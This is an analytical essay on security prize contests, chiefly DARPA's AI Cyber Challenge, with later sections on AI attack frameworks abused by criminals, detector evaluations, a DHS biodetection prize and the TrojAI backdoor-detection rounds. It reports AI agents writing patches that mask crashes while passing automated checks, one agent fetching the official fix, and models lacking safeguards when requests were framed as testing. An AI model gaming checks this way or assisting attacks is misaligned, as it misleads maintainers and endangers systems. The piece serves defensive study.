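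| When the entries arrive | Ten flaws found | Three flaws found and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All immediately | 10 × 2 = 20 | 3 × (2 + 6 + 4) = 36 |
| Proofs immediately, patches halfway through | 10 × 2 = 20 | 3 × (2 + 4.5 + 3.25) = 29.25 |
| All at the deadline | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 × (1 + 3 + 2) = 18 |

The team that repairs flaws wins in every row. If both teams submit immediately, the team that only proves flaws needs 18 of them to tie. It can win with ten only if it is much faster. Ten immediate proofs earn 20 points, while three flaws proved and repaired at the deadline earn 18.

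Mistakes have little effect on the score. If the repairing team also submitted nine worthless patches, with all its entries on one task, half of its entries would be wrong and it would still have 33.75 points. The relative weights of proofs and patches matter far more. If each earned one point, the team that found ten flaws would have won by 10 to 6, so a contest that includes repair can still mainly reward finding flaws.

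### Patches without a proof

DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), which governed the semifinal, also favoured repair. Each further proof of a flaw added fewer points than the one before, while each repair added the same number. But a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved, so a system that was good at repair but poor at finding flaws had little chance to earn points for repairs.

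DARPA dropped this condition for the final. A patch could earn its 6 points on its own if another team or the organisers had an input that triggered the flaw, which the judges needed to test the patch.

Three of the seven finalists built systems that could write patches without a proof. Zhang and colleagues note that this helps with flaws that are obvious in the code but hard to trigger. It is also riskier, so the teams delayed submitting these patches. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, and Lacrosse's waited until half an hour before the deadline.

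DARPA's decision to make the proof of vulnerability optional matters for steering because a proof can also be the starting point for an attack. If an agency requires a proof with every patch, every entrant has to build a tool for finding flaws that attackers could exploit. DARPA still gave teams a strong reason to submit proofs. A team with a working patch could gain another 6 points by proving the flaw and linking the two entries, so a team that wanted to win had to be good at both proving flaws and patching them.

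DARPA could have paid for patches alone, since the organisers already had inputs that triggered the flaws they had planted. That would have given teams less reason to improve at finding flaws. But the judges would have lost the extra inputs they used to catch weak patches, and nobody would have had a reason to prove that there was an unknown flaw in the real software.

### The duty to publish

DARPA ran the contest under the general prize law, so it needed the teams' consent to any claim on their systems, which it obtained through the contest rules. A team that accepted a semifinal or final prize had to release both its semifinal and final systems under an approved open-source licence within two weeks of the final. If the team did not, DARPA could publish them itself. The $1 million small-business prizes did not have this requirement.

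The rules exempted anything a team had owned before the contest began and any commercial product its system relied on. The second exemption covers commercial language models, so a hospital that downloads one of the systems may still have to pay an AI company for the model it uses. Teams that trained their own models had to release them, but they could keep the training data private as long as the organisers had access to it.

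DARPA's *Open Source Archive* lists all seven finalists' systems, the contest tasks, and the scoring software. Other developers can test new repair tools on the same tasks, but attackers can also download the systems.

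## What the AI Cyber Challenge produced and who used it

In the scored final, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, which meant the systems had found 77% and repaired 61%. After a recount, DARPA corrected the total to 63, raising the shares to 86% and 68%. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, uses the original total, and ACTION AI Institute, whose research underlies one finalist's system, gives the 77% figure on its website.

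Teams repaired 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of those they found. DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified.

In the semifinal a year earlier, entries had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the contest, because the final had different tasks, teams could run their own cloud computing, and the language models had changed. DARPA slides list GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 among the three models that teams used most, and neither was available during the semifinal.

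The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, though the counts differ. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Woeste reports in the OpenSSF article *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27.

Not all of the 27 were security problems. Some projects had fixed the fault before the engineers got to it, and an existing free testing service had already found one. Others did not break any promise the project makes to its users. The Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading Office files, warns that any kind of error may occur when the library processes a document, so it does not count a file that merely causes an error as a flaw. More than half of the 25 on Zhang and colleagues' list were in POI or a similar library for PDF files. The number of flaws that an attacker could have used is therefore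 probably well below 25.

### Speed, cost and the ranking

Teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average. That is fast for software working unattended, but the average excludes flaws that no team patched and the time a maintainer would need to check each patch.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152. In its announcement, DARPA described this as the cost per competition task, but one of its office directors called it the cost per successful task on the podcast. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the teams' spending in the final, which totaled about $355,500 by Zhang and colleagues' figures, slightly less than the total on DARPA's slides. Divided among 371 attempts (seven teams with 53 tasks each), that is about $958 per attempt.

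A buyer would care more about the cost of a correct patch. The figures that Zhang and colleagues published make it possible to work this out for each team, counting all its spending on computing and language models, including what it spent on finding flaws:

| Team | Final score | Patches judged | Correct | Accuracy | Cost per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | 84% | $3,300 |
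| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | 79% | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | 32% | $1,600 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | 23% | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | 100% | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | 75% | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

These costs are many times $152 but still modest. DARPA notes that bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

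The final scores are a poor measure of whose methods were best, because several systems failed partway through. One task, on the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it caused the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori to fail. Lacrosse's system stopped working after running out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Even the winner's system failed, without warning, on every task from one Java library. Reliability matters to anyone who would use such a tool, but the scores don't separate it from skill at repair.

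### What simpler tools could already do

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing methods on the same flaws. To find them, they used fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of generated inputs until one makes it crash. They gave it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each part of a program that contained a flaw, and repeated this three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

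To repair the flaws, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with a language model whose training data ended before the organisers prepared the final. For each flaw, they gave the agent an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws, for about $120 in model costs. A minimal repair agent taken from the winning team's system repaired 31.

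These conditions were much easier than the contest's. The fuzzer searched only where there was a bug to find, and the coding agent started from a proof, which a finalist would have had to produce itself. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying such methods reliably to every task would have finished in the top three.

Together, the finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks that pointed to a recent code change. Language models helped because they could read the code and construct an input to suit it. For example, random input almost never reaches a flaw behind a step that unpacks compressed data. The finalists also repaired 16 flaws that neither repair agent could, but they failed to repair nine that at least one of the agents had repaired.

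By this measure, about two-fifths of what the contest's systems found and repaired was beyond the simpler methods. The rest still had some value, because running those methods without supervision on dozens of unfamiliar projects is hard. But an agency that wants to know what its funding achieved should run the simpler methods itself on the same tasks before it announces the results.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

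Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed automatic checks like the contest's, including the project's own tests. Security experts read the patches and rejected 20, leaving the 33 correct repairs. The agent's success rate across all the flaws was 84% by the automatic checks but 52% by expert review. The minimal agent did slightly worse, with 26 of its 57 passing patches wrong.

Many of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, the agent sometimes only capped the number of repetitions. Other patches broke something that no test covered. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another removed an instruction that frees memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

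The contest tested patches against more crashing inputs for each flaw, but some of the 43 accepted patches would probably fail a human review too. The teams' patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, but it doesn't measure how many accepted patches would fail, and it counts duplicates and patches that did not compile as errors. The two teams with the lowest accuracy lost most of it in bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish scored 100% on only 11 patches, though it probably helped that the team fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch.

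Zhang and colleagues compare the two leading teams' error rate of 16–21% with the simpler agents' rate of 38–46%. The comparison is rough because the agents' rate covers only patches that had already passed the automatic checks.

Newer models still write many patches that stop a crash without fully fixing the flaw. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), researchers at Northwestern University had three generations of Claude try to repair 112 real flaws, then ran the tests that each project's developers had written for the official fix. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. Over the three generations, the gap between the two rates narrowed only from 33.9 to 29.5 percentage points. About 95% of the patches in every generation passed the projects' older tests,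 so those tests caught few of the faulty ones.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one of these cases, from the programming language PHP. The official fix corrected the faulty logic. An AI-style patch threw an error whenever the input looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke calls that PHP should accept. Only the developers' new test distinguished the two patches.

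Automatic checks can also reward an agent that looks up the answer. Pogorelec reports that one agent with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that a general coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 public repair tasks on a budget of at most $5 per task. It cautions that the agent may have memorised the published fixes, and that each task tested the patch against only one crashing input. DARPA's contest was better protected against both problems because the organisers wrote new flaws and pooled the crashing inputs of all the teams.

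AI models do worse on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex real flaws and found that few of the repairs were complete and left the program's behaviour intact. They deliberately chose difficult flaws, so the result does not apply to routine repairs. It is relevant to critical infrastructure, where a subtly wrong patch may be more dangerous than a known flaw that staff are watching.

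If a contest pays based on automated checks alone, better models will push most entries toward a perfect score while a sizeable share of the patches remain wrong. Human review is the obvious remedy, and it need not be expensive. Checking Claude Code's patches took about one person-week. At that rate, checking all 202 patches that counted toward accuracy in the final would have taken one expert about a month. The scored round ended in early July and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August, so a small panel could have finished the review before DARPA paid out the $8.5 million in prizes.

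### From released code to repaired software

All seven finalists released their systems, but outsiders had trouble running them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the code more than half a year after the final and called all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system needs more than 20 cloud machines and was written for a cloud environment that the organisers have since shut down. Each team also built its system as a single block, so nobody could easily combine one team's bug finder with another's patcher.

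Chin and colleagues offer their own framework as the solution, and their verdict on the seven finalists is a little too harsh. Their own table shows that three teams released standalone versions and a fourth published a guide to running its system locally. One of these, from Trail of Bits, runs on a laptop. Still, DARPA's rules required only an open licence, not software that a stranger could run. The contest also gave every finalist generous cloud computing, so teams had little reason to build for smaller machines.

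The framework, OSS-CRS, runs parts of the contest systems on ordinary machines and enforces a spending limit. Chin and colleagues used it to run the winner's system and found ten unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and the FuzzingBrain system, so their hosting doesn't depend on a research grant or a single team.

DARPA's $1.4 million bonus fund rewarded teams more directly for using their tools on important software. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, when the scheme ended in March 2026. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw, and left $570,000 unspent.

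Woeste gives separate figures for some teams, including how many of the flaws they found had been fixed. FuzzingBrain had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. Team Atlanta had found 25 with OSS-CRS, of which nine had fixes and eight more had fixes on the way. These figures may overlap with DARPA's 83, so they can't simply be added. They are better evidence of protection than any of the competition scores, because a maintainer who accepts a fix has judged it by the project's own standards.

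The companies that run power, water and hospitals have been much slower to adopt these systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Some of the others did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some were interested but could not get permission. Many infrastructure organisations also struggle to install patches because their equipment is old or heavily customised. A fix to an open-source library protects a water plant only after the supplier includes it in an update and the plant installs that update.

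Health care was supposed to benefit in particular. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the agency committed $20 million to the contest's prizes and to putting the technology to use. Cybersecurity Dive's best example of uptake is Trail of Bits, which works with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices and says it has fixed many. The contest had produced a team that could do this work, but the team then had to build an entirely new system for it, because software in medical devices usually comes as compiled machine code and the contest had given entrants readable source code.

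### Would general models have done it anyway?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, eight months after DARPA announced the winners. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says that this general-purpose model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If AI companies were about to deliver such a tool anyway, the contest made the safeguard available only months earlier at most.

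The finalists think the contest's teams were using AI to find flaws before Mythos did. Nighswander called Mythos "very cool" but said such work was nothing new to the teams. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argued that the contest's systems do similar work far more cheaply, and that a company might spend $50,000 or more on Claude before noticing.

The first claim has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, but found it unclear how much Mythos helps in practice with discovering flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a data-transfer program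 that people had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The claim about price is weaker. The contest's systems run largely on the same companies' models, and about 94% of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The winner's system cost about $103,000 to run for six days. Theori's staff also have an interest in the comparison because the company sells a commercial version of its system.

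*Myths in R2Land*, by a software maintainer who writes as pancake (2026), describes an experience that favours the general models. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects, and pancake signed up radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Two weeks later 372 reports arrived, each with steps to reproduce the fault, and pancake spotted no false alarms. That is more than four times as many flaws as all seven finalists reported under the bonus scheme, and they came from a single project. These counts ignore severity, and DARPA capped what a team could earn from any one project, but the difference is too large to dismiss. An earlier OpenAI tool had already led to a round of fixes in the same code. Pancake also gives some of the credit to the software Anthropic built around the model to check each finding. That software does much the same job as a contest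 system.

The scanner leaves repairs to the maintainer, and radare2 has only one, who works on it as a hobby. Mozilla had the same problem on a larger scale. pancake estimates that the 271 fixes for Mythos's findings in one Firefox release took over 100 developers about two months. Chin and colleagues write that curl closed its bounty scheme after a flood of unconfirmed AI reports. Justin Cappos, who helped design the contest's format, similarly calls many AI-written bug reports "a lot of junk" in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*. DARPA was right in 2023 to make repair the centre of its contest, because fixing flaws is still hard now that finding them is easy.

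It is less certain whether the contest made automated repair available sooner. In 2025, a general coding agent could already fix half of the planted flaws if someone supplied the proof, and such agents have improved since. The contest's main contribution was to combine finding, proving and repairing flaws in one process that ran without people. As a result, the open-source projects that finalists examined soon after the final may have been protected up to 14 months earlier, which is the time between the contest's results and Anthropic's free scans. That estimate assumes that the scans would have caught the same flaws and that nobody else would have found them first. Infrastructure operators that have adopted none of these tools have so far gained almost nothing beyond the fixes that reach them through ordinary updates.

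A direct comparison would narrow the range. Someone could give a contest system and a current general agent the same language model, budget and set of flaws, and ask maintainers to judge the patches without knowing which tool wrote them. The flaws would have to be new, because DARPA has published the tasks from the final and newer models may have trained on them.

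## When a defensive contest also helps attackers

Finding a software flaw can help attackers as well as the software's owner. Repairing it favors the owner more, since an attacker gains nothing when a hospital fixes its software. This is the best argument for DARPA's decision in the AI Cyber Challenge to pay more for patches than for proofs that a flaw exists.

But a repair protects only the computers it is installed on. The others still have the flaw, and the published repair gives attackers a good idea of where it is. So how much defenders gain from finding flaws faster depends on how quickly they install the repairs, and a contest between software tools does little to speed up installation.

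### A patch in an hour, a hospital in 491 days

The finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, but patching software in health care takes an average of 491 days, according to Jen Roberts of ARPA-H in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*.

Suppose everyone learns of a flaw on the same day. Developers need *w* days to write a patch, the hospital needs another *h* days to install it, and an attacker needs *k* days to prepare an attack. The hospital is then exposed for

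*w* + *h* − *k*

days, or not at all if the result is below zero. The table uses Roberts's 491 days as the installation time in the first three rows. The other numbers are hypothetical.

| Situation | Writing the patch | Installing it | Preparing the attack | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the patch | 30 days | 491 days | 21 days | 500 days |
| AI writes it in under an hour | 0 | 491 days | 21 days | 470 days |
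| AI also speeds up the attacker | 0 | 491 days | 2 days | 489 days |
| As above, but the hospital installs quickly | 0 | 14 days | 2 days | 12 days |

Automating the patch removes only 6% of the exposure. If the same technology also helps the attacker, the patch arrives 30 days sooner and the attack 19 days sooner, so the hospital is exposed for 11 fewer days. If people could already write the patch in ten days, the technology would lengthen the exposure by nine days. Faster installation, shown in the last row, removes 477 days of exposure.

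Hospitals also patch at different speeds, which the average doesn't show. If half install a patch after 7 days and half after 975, the average is still 491 days. An attacker who needs 21 days is too late to break into the faster half, but one who needs two days has five days to do it. Faster attacks therefore endanger even the hospitals that patch promptly.

Whoever finds a flaw often tells only the maintainer, and attackers learn of it when the patch comes out. In that case, the time spent writing the patch doesn't add to the exposure, so the slow hospital is exposed for 470 days whether the patch took an hour or a month to write. Writing patches quickly helps mainly when attackers already know about the flaw or would soon have found it, which is becoming more common as AI makes flaws easier to find.

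In its assessment of the AI threat up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI tools to increase attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes. By December 2026 the agency was advising organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital with old or customised equipment can't cut its patching time from 491 days to a few hours through effort alone. An agency that wants to protect hospitals might do more good by funding ways to test and install updates safely on such equipment than by funding tools that write patches even faster.

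### Should defenders teach AI to attack?

Some researchers think defenders should deliberately build attack skill. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economics of crime. Tailored attacks used to take weeks of skilled work, so criminals saved them for valuable targets and used crude automated attacks on everyone else. This partly protected small organisations, which weren't worth the effort of a tailored attack.

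An attack pays on average if

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is what a success is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a break-in is worth $10,000. If each attempt takes $2,000 of a specialist's time, the attacker must succeed more than once in five attempts. If an AI agent does the work for $5, one success in 2,000 attempts is enough to break even. The agent doesn't have to be an expert, and it can fail nearly all the time.

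Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI companies' safeguards will not stop this. A company can filter attack material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and screen its answers. But attackers can take a model with public weights, run it on their own machines without any screening, and retrain it to stop refusing. They also argue that finding flaws is not enough for defenders, who need to know which flaws attackers would use and in what combination.

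One proposal has three steps. Researchers would first build tests that cover an attack from beginning to end, since existing tests omit several stages. They would then train agents to find flaws in real software, instead of scripting each step for a general model. Finally, the attack agents would stay inside audited practice networks, and developers would use the findings to train agents that can only defend.

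Events since February have strengthened the claim that AI will get better at attacking with or without government contests. In February, the best agent that Zhuo and colleagues listed could produce a working proof for 28.9% of the flaws in a test on large software projects. In December, Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. Both are general-purpose models, and OpenAI did not need a government contest to produce them.

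That progress also weakens the case for a special effort. If general models can already attack a practice network, a defender with approved access can use one instead of training another. A new attack contest would mostly help people who can't get such access or want a cheaper tool, including many criminals.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They found that defenders were using it to detect threats but not yet widely to sort and repair flaws. If repair is the bottleneck, better attack agents will mainly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. They propose giving defenders access to new models before everyone else.

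Wenbo Guo co-authored both papers, and their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Both call for defenders to have strong tools first, and both depend on someone keeping those tools from attackers in the meantime. The argument for teaching AI to hack is reasonable for a closed test facility, but much weaker for a public contest that requires winners to publish their code, because publication removes the containment that Zhuo and colleagues rely on.

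### What attackers used in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs connect to a language model and direct AI agents through an attack. Their developers made them for red teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

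The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. The agency saw no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that defenders' main problem is not a lack of insight into how attackers think, since many already knew what to fix.

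Three weeks earlier, the same agency had given a slightly different picture. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that developers were finding and fixing flaws in record numbers, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in a month, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match. Both statements can be true, because the autumn attackers mostly used old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, rather than the flaws AI had just found in well-known software. Attackers may not have started using those newer flaws yet.

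The NCSC named Artex as the framework getting the most attention. Its author, a Chinese security engineer, released it as open source in the summer of 2026. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, Greig (2026) reports that some intrusions reached privileged access in less than three hours, and that both criminals and state-backed groups used the tool. Most of the attackers' copies that investigators examined ran on Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. Zhuo and colleagues had predicted this about safeguards.

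None of the six frameworks the NCSC named, and none of the similar tools Google listed, came from an AI Cyber Challenge finalist. These warnings contain no evidence that attackers have used a finalist's system, which is reassuring but not conclusive. A criminal who privately searches open-source code for flaws leaves no trace on a victim's network, so investigators would have trouble telling which tool found the flaw.

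The contest's design may have limited how much it helped attackers. The finalists' systems read source code, while the autumn attackers mostly went after badly secured live systems. Entrants had to show that an attacker could reach a flaw, but they did not have to write code that exploited it. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Air & Space Forces Magazine in August 2025 that this was fortunate, because language models were much worse at writing such code than at writing patches. Models have since become far better at it. The systems were also hard for outsiders to run, which frustrated defenders and presumably attackers too.

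A different contest is linked to the attacks. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent held a competition in which 238 teams had to build AI agents that could attack test systems fully automatically, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). The second edition drew 610 teams. A system called Cairn first ran in full on the day of that contest, came third, and was the only entry to solve all 54 problems. Cairn is open source and is one of the six frameworks on the NCSC's list.

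*AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported in October that at least three groups had abused Cairn in operations that hit more than 100 organisations. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign in which Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn against at least 19 organisations and got access or data at ten. Amazon's investigators think Cairn may have found a previously unknown flaw during an attack on a university, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026). Many of Cairn's attempts failed, including one that went on for 16 hours.

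Tencent is a company, so this case does not show a government program going wrong. Cairn's developers might also have built and released it without any contest. Still, the contest gave teams a reason to build the best attack agent they could, and criminals now have one of the best. The AI Cyber Challenge at least made its entrants work on repair as well.

Some governments want the attack skills these contests develop. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* counts at least seven automated hacking contests in China since 2017. A team from a Chinese military university won the first, and by 2021 a military laboratory was hosting its own. CSET points out that running such events puts the military in an ideal position to pick out the best tools and people. For such a sponsor, help for attackers is part of the benefit, even if the published aim is defence.

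### Forgers and detectors in one evaluation

In other defensive contests, entrants build detectors instead of patches. A patch still works after an attacker has read it, but a detector may not, because anyone who can run it can also find out what it misses.

NIST tests both sides in a single evaluation called GenAI, which began with a pilot in 2024. Generator teams receive sets of documents and have an AI system write short summaries meant to pass for human work. Detector teams receive a mix of human and machine summaries and estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote each one.

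Researchers often score such detectors by how often they rate a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Suppose the same detector scores 90% against one year's generators and 70% against the next year's. The generators have become better at producing text that passes as human, which was their teams' task in the evaluation.

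This design makes sense because a detector trained only on clumsy forgeries will fail on good ones. Somebody has to supply the good ones. But half of the evaluation rewards deception, so the public could end up worse at spotting fakes even if entries on both sides improve. The contest's success depends on whether detectors improve against the forgeries that people meet outside it.

An agency can limit how much a contest helps attackers by collecting and releasing only the forged texts, not the systems that wrote them. Detector developers need only the texts for practice, and forgers would learn less from the contest than detector developers do. It would also help to cover generator teams' costs but offer them no prize, since their work is meant to test the detectors.

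### A prize for recognising unknown pathogens

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a contest in September 2026 for detecting biological threats. According to the official listing, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), entrants must write algorithms that find these threats in environmental metagenomic data, which covers the mixed genetic material of everything in a sample, such as air or waste water. A dangerous organism may account for a tiny part of that material.

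Existing detection systems mostly compare a sample with a library of known pathogens, which fails if someone has designed an organism that isn't in the library. DHS therefore wants algorithms that recognise general signs of a threat, even a new one. Camden (2026), in *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*, adds that each result must come with an explanation and a confidence score, so that emergency staff can decide how to act on it.

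The money comes in three stages. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) gives the details:

| Stage | What the teams do | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| One, finished in November 2026 | Submit a proposal | Up to $10,000 for each of 8 finalists |
| Two, now under way | Develop and demonstrate a prototype | Up to $75,000 for each of up to 3 teams |
| Three | Undergo a blinded test | Up to $450,000 for the winner, $150,000 for the runner-up and $74,990 in smaller prizes |

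The contest offers $999,990 in total. The prizes add up to that amount only if the first stage has ten finalists, so DHS may have been ready to fund two more teams than it chose.

The blinded test at the end is a good idea, given what happened in an earlier US contest. The Scientist reported on a $1 million prize for identifying species in raw DNA data, also aimed at detecting dangerous organisms. Entrants could submit a program repeatedly and see its score each time. One entrant complained of spending the last month optimizing for the scoring algorithm instead of doing the proper work. A held-out test leaves teams much less room to do this.

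This prize looks better on the test of exposure than a contest to find software flaws. An algorithm that detects a pathogen does not help anyone make one, so the contest should do little to hasten the danger. The main worry is that someone with unlimited access to a winning detector could learn which threats it misses and use that knowledge to evade it, so DHS would do well to keep the most sensitive parts private.

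The benefit is also uncertain. DHS describes the prize as the first step in a larger effort, and an algorithm protects nobody until sensors supply it with samples and someone acts on its alarms. Entrants keep full ownership of the intellectual property they bring to the contest, so DHS may have to negotiate before it can use a winning system widely.

### Open, delayed and restricted release

How much a contest helps attackers depends partly on who gets the entries afterwards. An agency has three main options, each with a different drawback:

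| Release rule | Who can use the tool at first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | Nobody can take the tool back |
| Delayed release | Selected defenders, then everyone | The head start ends when attackers find an equally good tool |
| Restricted access | Approved users only | Small organisations may be left out, and few outsiders can check the tool |

DARPA chose open publication for the AI Cyber Challenge because much of the world's software depends on volunteers who could never pay for a commercial security tool. Roberts described smaller health-care institutions as "target rich, but cyber poor". A free tool can reach both groups, and other developers can inspect and improve it.

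Artex shows that a tool can't be recalled once its code is published. Its author disowned the attacks in October 2026 and withdrew the code, but Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, found several people still giving it away. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these panels belonged to researchers, and the publicity surely attracted users, so the withdrawal didn't necessarily cause the growth, but it clearly didn't prevent it. The security company ThreatBook later discontinued another abused tool, CyberStrikeAI, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

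Delaying a tool's public release can give defenders a head start. Suppose an agency lets hospitals' software suppliers use a new flaw finder for six months before it publishes the code. This can hold attackers back for up to six months without slowing the suppliers. But if general AI models give attackers the same ability after four months, the last two months of delay only keep the tool from volunteers who could have used it. And if hospitals take 491 days to install the resulting patches, six months is too short for most of them. The agency could instead publish the code once enough hospitals have installed the patches, or on a set final date if that never happens.

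Restricting access goes further. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the public to prevent abuse and gave it to selected organisations. But this restricts only one developer's model. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group says it has found 1,000 flaws with its own AI, some of them at a hacking contest. Restriction therefore delays attackers' access to similar tools, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead the restricted tool is.

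An agency can apply different publication rules to different things a contest produces. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams privately reported the real flaws they found to the software's maintainers, while their entire systems became public. DARPA could also have released the parts of each system that write and test patches immediately and delayed releasing the parts that search for flaws. Separating them would have taken work, because the finalists built their systems as single blocks, but DARPA could have required separate parts in the rules from the start.

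## Contests in inspecting and testing AI models

In some contests, entrants inspect an AI model for hidden behaviour that somebody planted in it, or attack it to see whether it will break its own rules. These contests can produce a defence that others adopt, a measurement that developers can try to improve, or only a list of failures. An adopted defence shortens the exposure period directly, but a measurement or a list shortens it only if a developer acts on it.

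### Hidden triggers and the TrojAI rounds

In AI, a trojan is behaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model that reads road signs might work correctly until it sees a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, which it mistakes for a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the fault because the testers don't know about the square.

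IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI program in 2020 to find such models and held the last rounds in late 2024. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the agency had in mind a buyer who gets a finished model from a supplier or a public website and never sees the training data.

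For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models and planted triggers in about half of them. Teams had to write software that examines one model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. The organisers eventually built 19,264 models, from small malware filters to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Four groups of companies and universities worked under IARPA research contracts, and other teams could enter through a public leaderboard. The main reward was therefore research funding, not a prize. Fewer outsiders took part than the organisers had hoped.

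### Scoring detectors on unseen models

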